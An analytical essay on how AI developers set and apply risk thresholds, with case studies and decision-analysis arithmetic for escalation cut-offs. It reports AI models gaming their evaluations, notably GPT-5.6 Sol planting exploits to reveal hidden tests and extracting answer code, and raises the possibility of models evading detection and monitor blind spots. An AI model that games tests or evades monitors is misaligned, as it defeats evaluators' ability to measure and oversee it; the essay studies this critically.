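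Most developers also commit to little monitoring of changes outside the model that could raise its risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled or finding easier ways to make it misbehave. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on this measure. A model that was below a threshold at release could cross it a year later without changing. Regular retesting would help, but seven developers barely commit to a schedule. Naver, a South Korean company, promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

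The review seems too harsh on one point, its finding that no developer has a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse. It gives a maximum rate of successful attacks as an example of such a threshold. xAI's limit on answers to restricted queries looks very much like one, whether or not it is set at the right level. The researchers may have credited the limit under another heading.

The overall scores are themselves a case of sorting by judgement, and small differences between them mean little. With criteria of average weight, raising three of the 65 from 25 to 50 per cent would add more than a point to a company's total, enough to reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers revised their scores until few disagreements remained, which probably made the scores better but leaves no record of how far two people would have agreed independently. SaferAI also helped to write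 the framework of G42, which came third. (The review discloses this.)

Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while the review by Stelling and colleagues gave them 20 and 21 per cent. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the text of the frameworks, where Meta makes firmer commitments, whereas other assessors also count published research and model cards. Both rankings can be right about what they measure, but neither shows whether a threshold is set at the right level, since a developer can earn full marks for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high.

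### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than most of the frameworks. Signatories of its safety and security chapter must define measurable tiers for each serious risk. These tiers must be based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the level the model has already reached. Signatories must also justify how their use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, and may proceed only if they find the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin.

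The code does not set the size of the margin, but it requires the margin to cover uncertainties such as improvements in a model after testing, safeguards that users get round, and tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability. Signatories should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. This in effect requires a record of past assessment errors, which hardly any framework contains.

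OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, one company's response to these demands, sets three tiers each for cyber risks, biological and other weapons risks, and loss of control. It describes the cyber tiers as "measurable thresholds", but a model is in the second tier if it provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which is no easier to measure than the High level. The document gives no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor such misuse after release. The code allows developers to use alternatives to tiers only for risks outside its list of four, and manipulation is on that list. However, the public document is a summary, and the fuller version that goes to the EU's AI Office may contain the missing tiers.

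The new *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far less than the *Preparedness Framework* counts as severe harm. Yet the new framework's second and third tiers for biological weapons repeat the older one's descriptions of High and Critical almost word for word. If OpenAI had based its thresholds on an amount of harm, they should have changed when that amount was cut to a small fraction. More likely, the company first chose abilities that seemed alarming and attached the harm figures separately. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it supports the review's finding that developers have not shown how their thresholds relate to the risk they accept.

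### Anthropic gives up the binary trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to pause if a model reached a capability threshold without the corresponding safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues ranked version 2.2, from May 2025, first. It was the only one to receive full marks for how often it required tests, because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power.

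Even under that version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that its own model would add little to the risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Thresholds of this kind depend partly on the safeguards of the least careful developer, which tests of the model cannot measure.

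Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the switch with risk reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models and the protection its safeguards provide, and a roadmap of safety goals. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" and Transformer's "The end of voluntary pauses" both reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

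Part of Anthropic's explanation was that the risk had become hard to measure. Its models were now good enough at biology that quick tests could no longer show the risk was low, but those tests didn't show it was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more capable models were available by the time they finished. A yes-or-no rule is hard to apply when the evidence stays near the cut-off for months. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act, and that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

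The measurement problem is real, and a report can convey uncertainty that a label would hide, but neither point required Anthropic to drop the trigger. It could have decided in advance to count ambiguous results as a crossing, as OpenAI has done in some cases. The case for dropping the trigger depends more on the competitive argument, which would apply equally if the tests were perfect.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME magazine that he worried about a gradual increase in danger with no single moment that sets off an alarm. This is the strongest objection to the change. Under the old policy, an outsider could say beforehand what kind of finding should stop a release. With a risk report, the company sees the results before it judges whether the risk is acceptable, and by then it has a finished model and customers waiting. Outside reviewers can criticise the reasoning, but the commitments they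 can compare it with are less fixed.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during the development of a Critical model but had never specified them. It said only that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified them. This mattered little while no model was near the Critical level. By August 2026, however, one of OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI suspected that another, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

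On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, called this a rewrite and attributed it to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in the framework.

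The August announcement already contains one new escalation rule, which is more exact than anything in the framework. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a fragment of text during training or testing with tools. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

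OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. In return, the company gets a rule that settles doubtful cases in advance, with a deadline and a default. The High and Critical levels have no deadline or default. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it was unsure, but it says it did so "out of an abundance of caution", and it could decide differently in future.

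OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November 2026. It was still using the old labels on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That day it rated a new model for security research Critical and compared this with its predecessor's High rating. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, arranges the company's protections by stage, from research through internal use to public release. This is roughly the structure OpenAI had promised in August.

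On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a more radical change in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would use the same series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

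A shared number would make it harder for each company to interpret "meaningful" in its own favour. But perplexity measures harm even less directly than xAI's answer rate does. It may rank models by general ability quite well, but two models with the same perplexity could still differ greatly in what they know about pathogens or how readily they help an attacker. OpenAI accepts that interpreting such standards would "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

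## Cases in which a threshold decision turned on the scoring

Developers' frameworks leave much to judgement, and five cases from 2025 and 2026 show how that judgement interacts with a score. They show that a problem can occur, but not how often it does. The cases are also unrepresentative, because most automated scores become public only if a company decides to explain itself or something goes badly wrong.

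### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks. This test usually produces a *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself runs. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

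METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR could count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or exclude it.

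Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of equal length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. The table shows its success rate under each treatment of the cheating, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | Estimated time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
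| Left out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the invented example, the time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first treatment, equal to them under the second and longer under the third. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. In May, METR had put the limit of that range at 16 hours, and even the standard estimate's interval extends well beyond it.

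The standard method scores a model too low if it cheats on tasks that it could have solved honestly. But cheating that METR fails to detect counts as success under every scoring method, so the true figure could also be below 11.3 hours. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a change in wording could change the same model's score.

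The scoring method can change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a time horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would presumably be ahead of both.

METR then had to judge whether the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which does not specify a time horizon. It concluded that the model did not, because other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. This is a reasonable way to handle a failed measurement, but OpenAI supplied the benchmark results and METR's post does not include them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation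 as formal oversight.

If a later model cheated less, the three estimates would be closer together. METR would not necessarily find this reassuring, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

### Anthropic's test for a doubling of progress

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos Preview crossed its threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduces a way to look for such a doubling.

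Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score, using a statistical method that places the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on the same scale. It plotted the scores of its best models against time, chose a breakpoint and fitted a straight line to each side:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the breakpoint / points gained per year before it

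A ratio of 2 means the scores are rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as a breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the lowest ratio comes from a breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

A hypothetical example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. A company releases a model every three months. Each scores 4 points higher than the last, a rate of 16 points a year, until the newest, which scores 10 points higher than its predecessor.

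| Breakpoint | Gain after the breakpoint | Annual rate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model before the newest | 10 points in 3 months | 40 | 2.5 |
| Two models before | 14 points in 6 months | 28 | 1.75 |
| Three models before | 18 points in 9 months | 24 | 1.5 |

An earlier breakpoint combines the jump with more of the ordinary growth. The company could use the same scores to report that progress had more than doubled or that it had not, depending on which breakpoint it chose.

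The scores were also uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic says that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have changed the model's score. When Anthropic varied the data and the method, the upward bend remained but its size changed significantly.

Anthropic had intended the ratio mainly as a way to rule the threshold out. If overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up much, but a faster pace could have other causes, such as more staff or computing power. Since the ratio was well above 1, the company had to explain the increase. It gave four reasons for believing that AI had not doubled the pace:

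- The people who made the identifiable advances said in interviews that they had done so without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.
- The increase reflects work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any help from AI came from earlier models.
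- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank when Anthropic checked them. It admits that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias.

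The third reason can be turned into a rough calculation. Suppose progress rises with productivity raised to a power e, called the elasticity. If it takes a fortyfold gain in productivity to double progress, then

40^e = 2, so e = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and the reported fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If e were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double progress and the model would reach the threshold. Anthropic does not give its estimates of the elasticity, although its conclusion depends on them at least as much as on the breakpoint.

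The second reason is a fair objection to attributing the increase to Mythos Preview. But it also means that this test cannot detect a model's effect on research until the model's successors exist. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in any feedback loop, so the test is poorly suited to it.

Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, with "less confidence than for any prior model". Its main reason was daily experience. The official responsible for the scaling policy judged from employees' accounts and from watching their work that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the failures that Anthropic cites, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly repeating identical code, and recorded an unusually fast run as a new best. (This is the same error as repeating a borderline safety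 test and keeping the best result.)

The other evidence was weaker. Anthropic had used a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability, but could no longer do so because Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them. In a survey of 18 people, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that follow-up questions would lower these numbers, as they had for the previous model, but did not ask any. Asking them mainly of people who gave alarming answers would bias the results towards reassurance.

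METR (2026) had already criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but much the same criticism applies to a survey of 18 people.

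Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to partners working on cyber defence because of the model's hacking abilities, not because of the decision about this threshold. Anthropic states that the scaling policy did not require the restriction.

### Rule-out reasoning and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic could no longer use its research tasks to show that its model was below the threshold, and it relied on other evidence to conclude that the model had not crossed it. OpenAI was more cautious about Astra's hacking abilities. It announced on 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

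A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

A *rule-out standard* treats a model as dangerous unless the evidence shows that it is below the threshold. A *rule-in standard* treats it as safe unless the evidence shows that it is above. For a score x whose error has a standard deviation of s, and a threshold T, a common one-sided version is:

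rule-out: treat the model as having crossed unless x + 1.645s < T

rule-in: treat the model as having crossed only if x − 1.645s > T

In an invented test with T = 70 and s = 8, the rule-out standard lowers the effective cut-off to about 57, and the rule-in standard raises it to about 83. The table gives the probability that the developer treats a model as having crossed the threshold.

| Model's true score | Rule-out standard | Plain cut-off at 70 | Rule-in standard |
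|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 60 | 65% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 70 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 89% | 35% |

The choice of standard matters most when the test is imprecise. If s doubles to 16, the rule-out cut-off falls to about 44 and many more harmless models get extra safeguards. A rule-out standard therefore gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, whereas under a rule-in standard, a developer that wants to release its model benefits from a noisy test.

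A rule-out standard also has a weakness when models have saturated a test (scored near its maximum), because the test then gives no useful upper limit on their ability. If a developer relies on that test alone, every later model falls into the top category, and the label no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic could reasonably reply that daily use of Mythos Preview was better evidence than a saturated test, but that evidence was mostly the impressions of people at the company, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

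OpenAI had applied rule-out reasoning before. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, and described this in the system card as a precaution. Treating a model as High lets a company apply the safeguards without claiming that the model has the ability. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too.

OpenAI also took important steps with Astra before the model received its label. It introduced stricter security, monitored the model's use for risky actions and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI still described its evidence as preliminary.

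On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

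The threshold concerned unknown flaws, so even a perfect score on known ones would not meet it, and the expert-led tests were more relevant. In those tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI describes results for one browser and one operating system. Counting this as a crossing was sensible, but OpenAI has not published what result would have ruled out the Critical level in August, or how much the experts guided the model. The amount of guidance matters because the first route to the Critical level requires a model to work without human help.

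OpenAI announced at the same time that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of attempts to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for disallowed cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5 per cent still got through, and OpenAI does not give the refusal rate below which it would have delayed the release. Refusal is only one of several protections. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work.

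### Claude's ratings of its own research work

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives Anthropic's definitions of the three highest levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement.

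The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation levels.

More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at level 3, the level just below the cut-off for "leads". The boundary depends on how closely a person directs the work, which may be hard to tell from written records. If 10 per cent of the work truly belongs at level 4 and 80 per cent at level 3, a judge that labels all the level 4 work correctly but moves a fifth of the level 3 work up one level would place 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 26 per cent at level 4.

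Human ratings of the same tasks would make such an error easier to rule out. Raj, IT之家 and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* mention no such ratings and do not explain how Anthropic obtained the February figure. A separate model judged the levels, but both models were versions of Claude, and judges from one developer often make similar errors.

The closest available check comes from another index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared an automated judge with human evaluators on how much digital work AI models could complete. The judge's scores had closely matched human scores on earlier models. The judge then scored two newer models that were not used to calibrate it.

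| Model | Human evaluation | Automated judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, but it greatly exaggerated how much better the newer models were. If Anthropic's judge had the same error, the true share would be about 9 to 11 per cent instead of 26. This is only an illustration, because the two indexes cover different work and use different scales. The size of the increase is still worth checking, since a judge that scores newer models more leniently would also exaggerate growth.

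Anthropic could check the judge's labels fairly easily by asking the people who supervised much of this work to rate a random sample of a few hundred tasks without seeing those labels. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor its main measurements.

None of the three accounts describes a release or a safeguard that depended on the 26 per cent. The index is therefore a weaker example of a threshold decision than the others, although a government or a company might later attach a rule to it. The data is still useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice, and proposes additional measures. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls for more systematic evidence, because public evidence comes largely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

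Anthropic also disclosed that a system monitoring its AI agents flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people review about 50 of the highest-priority cases. If Anthropic simply sends people the top 50, the selection depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score would not change it. But people would not see a dangerous transcript ranked just below the top 50, however high its score.

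### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's handling of one ChatGPT account shows that a dangerous case can also reach human reviewers and not be escalated. On 10 February 2026, a user whose account the company had banned the previous June carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described these events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026).

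An automated system detected an OpenAI user's account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The case therefore met the threshold for a ban but not the threshold for a referral, and people made both decisions.

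The classifier had already sent this account's case to the reviewers, so a lower automated cut-off would not have changed the outcome. The reviewers then had to apply a criterion that Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* quotes as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that OpenAI said the activity did not meet the higher threshold for one. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* quotes the Canadian police as saying that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

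Less is certain about the internal debate. CGTN (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for its account that employees debated a referral. Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, adds from the newspaper's reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter does not address how many people were involved or whether anyone was overruled.

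OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible. O'Leary explains that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police.

Under a criterion based on a target, means and timing, a frightening conversation with no plan can fall below the threshold, even if reviewers believe the user is dangerous. The new approach lets reviewers infer a risk from other signs. It will probably catch more real threats, but it also leaves reviewers more room to disagree and will probably lead to more referrals of people who would never have hurt anyone.

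O'Leary's claim about the June account is also easier to make after the attack. A better test would give the original record, mixed with similar ones, to reviewers who did not know which user had become violent. OpenAI had begun to change its protocol several months before the letter, but O'Leary does not say whether it applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned.

Separately, OpenAI's system for finding banned users who return missed the attacker's second ChatGPT account. The company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary promised to improve that system and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence.

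OpenAI has not published the score that the June account received, the automated cut-off, the conversations, or the number of similar accounts that reviewers declined to refer. Without that number, it is unclear whether the new criterion would mean ten more referrals to the police or ten thousand.

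## Choosing cut-offs and designing escalation rules

Like OpenAI's new criterion for police referrals, every escalation rule trades missed threats against needless alarms. Decision analysis turns that trade into a cut-off.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being seriously harmful. Leaving it in the archive has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a serious case. Sending it to a reviewer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a needless review. Escalation is at least as cheap when

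p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a needless review, the cut-off is 1/(50 + 1), or about 2 per cent. Doctors use the same formula. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a cancer for which a missed diagnosis is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure. A patient should then have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20 per cent.

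The result is a probability, so the company has to convert it into a score. On the logistic curve fitted to the tenants' chatbot, a 2 per cent probability of harm corresponds to a score of about 31. The company's actual cut-off of 50 corresponds to 12 per cent, which is right only if a miss is about seven times as bad as a needless review. Any cut-off implies a ratio of this kind, even if the company has never discussed it.

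The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a constant bias in the probabilities shifts the effective cut-off by the same amount. If a judge understates every probability by one percentage point, a company that intends to review cases with a probability of at least 2 per cent will review only those with a true probability of at least 3 per cent. If the judge overstates every probability by two points, the company will review every case.

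Reviewers make mistakes too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes that a reviewed item still has some probability r of being wrong. Review then pays only if

probability of error > (cost of review / cost of error) + r

With a cost ratio of 2 per cent and a reviewer error rate, r, of 1 per cent, the cut-off rises to 3 per cent. Reviewing an item makes no sense if it is already less likely to be wrong than the reviewer's output, however serious an error would be.

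It seems best to keep the costs out of the judge's instructions. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four language models estimated probabilities for proposed code changes. When the prompt also described a tenfold cost for one kind of error, the models' decisions were worse than rejecting every change. The researchers then used software to apply the same cut-off to probabilities that the models had given under equal costs, and the losses fell for all four. (The resulting rule was still of little use, since it accepted at most 2.25 per cent of the changes.)

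### A choice between two cut-offs

Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are seriously harmful. At cut-off A, the judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. At cut-off B, which is lower, sensitivity rises to 98 per cent and specificity falls to 85 per cent.

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases caught | 90 | 98 |
| Serious cases missed | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless cases sent to a reviewer | 495 | 1,485 |
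| Total cost if a miss costs 50 needless reviews | 995 | 1,585 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 200 needless reviews | 2,495 | 1,885 |

Compared with A, B avoids eight misses but adds 990 needless reviews, or about 124 for each miss avoided. A is therefore the better choice unless a miss is worse than about 124 needless reviews. The formula also favours A at a ratio of 50, because only eight of the 998 extra cases that B escalates are serious. That is 0.8 per cent, well below the 2 per cent cut-off for that ratio.

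The break-even ratio of 124 is imprecise. If the company estimated the difference in sensitivity from 100 labelled serious cases, and B caught eight that A missed, the 95 per cent interval for that count would be about 3.5 to 15. The break-even ratio could then be anywhere from about 65 to 280.

### Net benefit

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits Vickers and Elkin with introducing a convenient way to make such comparisons in 2006. They subtract a penalty for false alarms from the share of cases that a test correctly catches:

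net benefit = caught / n − (false alarms / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of cases and p_t is the probability at which someone would choose to act. If a miss is as bad as 50 needless reviews, p_t is 1/51 and each false alarm subtracts a fiftieth of what a catch adds. The table gives the net benefit per 10,000 answers, with reviewing nothing always scoring zero.

| Cost of a miss, in needless reviews | Cut-off A | Cut-off B | Review everything |
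|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.5 | −50.5 | −890 |
| 50 | 80.1 | 68.3 | −98 |
| 200 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 89.5 | 96.5 | 90.1 |
| 10,000 | 90.0 | 97.9 | 99.0 |

If missing a serious case is as bad as 50 needless reviews, cut-off A is as useful as catching 80 serious cases with no false alarms. Cut-off B is worse than having no judge if a miss is only as bad as ten needless reviews.

Net benefit is particularly helpful when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, one of which had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor cannot tell from either fact which model to use.

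It is hard to decide how many needless reviews are as bad as one miss. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes this ratio as subjective and likely to vary between clinicians and between patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says the two harms are impossible to measure in most applications. But people who disagree about the ratio can still agree on the cut-off. For example, a manager who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 needless reviews and a safety officer who thinks it is as bad as 100 should both choose A.

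The formula is less suitable for catastrophic harm. If a miss were as bad as a million needless reviews, the cut-off would be one in a million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harm in a group of cases was below that level, the company would need about three million labelled cases from the group, none of them harmful. For a cut-off of 2 per cent, it would need about 150. The formula also treats two misses as twice as bad as one, and it allows savings on reviewers' wages to offset harm to people who never agreed to that trade-off.

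For harms of this size, a developer would do better to decide what miss rate it can accept and then fund the review and safeguards needed to reach it. Since nobody can verify a very small miss rate from a score, the developer should also limit what a model can do before someone reviews the case.

### A review band around the cut-off

If a cut-off has an automatic consequence, such as blocking an answer, an organisation can send cases that score just above or below it to a human reviewer. The width of this band should be based on the judge's measured error. The table assumes a cut-off of 50, a random error of 8 points, evenly spread scores and a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

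| Scores that go to a person | Share of all cases | Cases left on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.4% |
| 46 to 54 | 8% | 3.2% |
| 42 to 58 | 16% | 1.3% |
| 37 to 63 | 26% | 0.3% |

Each widening of the band corrects fewer errors per review than the one before. The last step sends another 10 per cent of cases to people and corrects another 1 per cent, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than a tenth as much as an error. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a break-even review cost of this kind for classifiers that pass ambiguous cases to experts. An organisation can estimate the cost of a review from reviewers' time and pay, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does for content moderation.

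A review band need not be symmetrical. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) finds that, with a fixed review budget, people should review the cases closest to a probability of 50 per cent. This holds only if the aim is to maximise correct decisions, which treats all errors alike. Suppose instead that a review counts as a loss of 1 unit, wrongly blocking an answer as a loss of 5 and missing a seriously harmful one as a loss of 50. The rule with the lowest expected loss is then to clear answers with a probability of harm below 2 per cent, block those above 80 per cent and review the rest.

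The tenants' company already sends every score of 50 or more to a reviewer, so a review band around 50 would only lower the cut-off to the bottom of the band.

Bands fail when the judge makes large, confident errors. The chemical and biological judge's errors in scoring conversations had a standard deviation of about 26 points, even with the average offset removed. A band wide enough to contain 90 per cent of such errors would extend 43 points either side of the cut-off. With a band that wide, the organisation would save very little work and would be better off looking for another judge.

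### A second stage and a second opinion

A fast, sensitive judge can screen everything, and a slower, more specific one can then check what it flags. Suppose cut-off B is the first stage, and a second judge keeps 95 per cent of the serious cases it receives and dismisses 90 per cent of the harmless ones. The reviewer then gets 93 serious cases and about 149 harmless ones. Cut-off A alone would have given her 90 serious cases and 495 harmless ones, so the two stages catch slightly more serious cases and leave her less than half as many cases to review.

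This arithmetic assumes that the second judge makes different mistakes from the first. If it misclassifies gas alarms in the same way, it will confirm the same false positives. It also never receives the two serious cases that the first stage missed, so the system can't be more sensitive than its first stage.

The gain from escalation may also be small. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a language model rechecked 31 per cent of 12,439 cases, but the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, rose by only 0.0041. The average cost per case roughly doubled, and the slowest 5 per cent of decisions took at least 23 seconds, up from about a fifth of a second. A 23-second delay is trivial when checking a document, but an agent could delete a great many files in that time.

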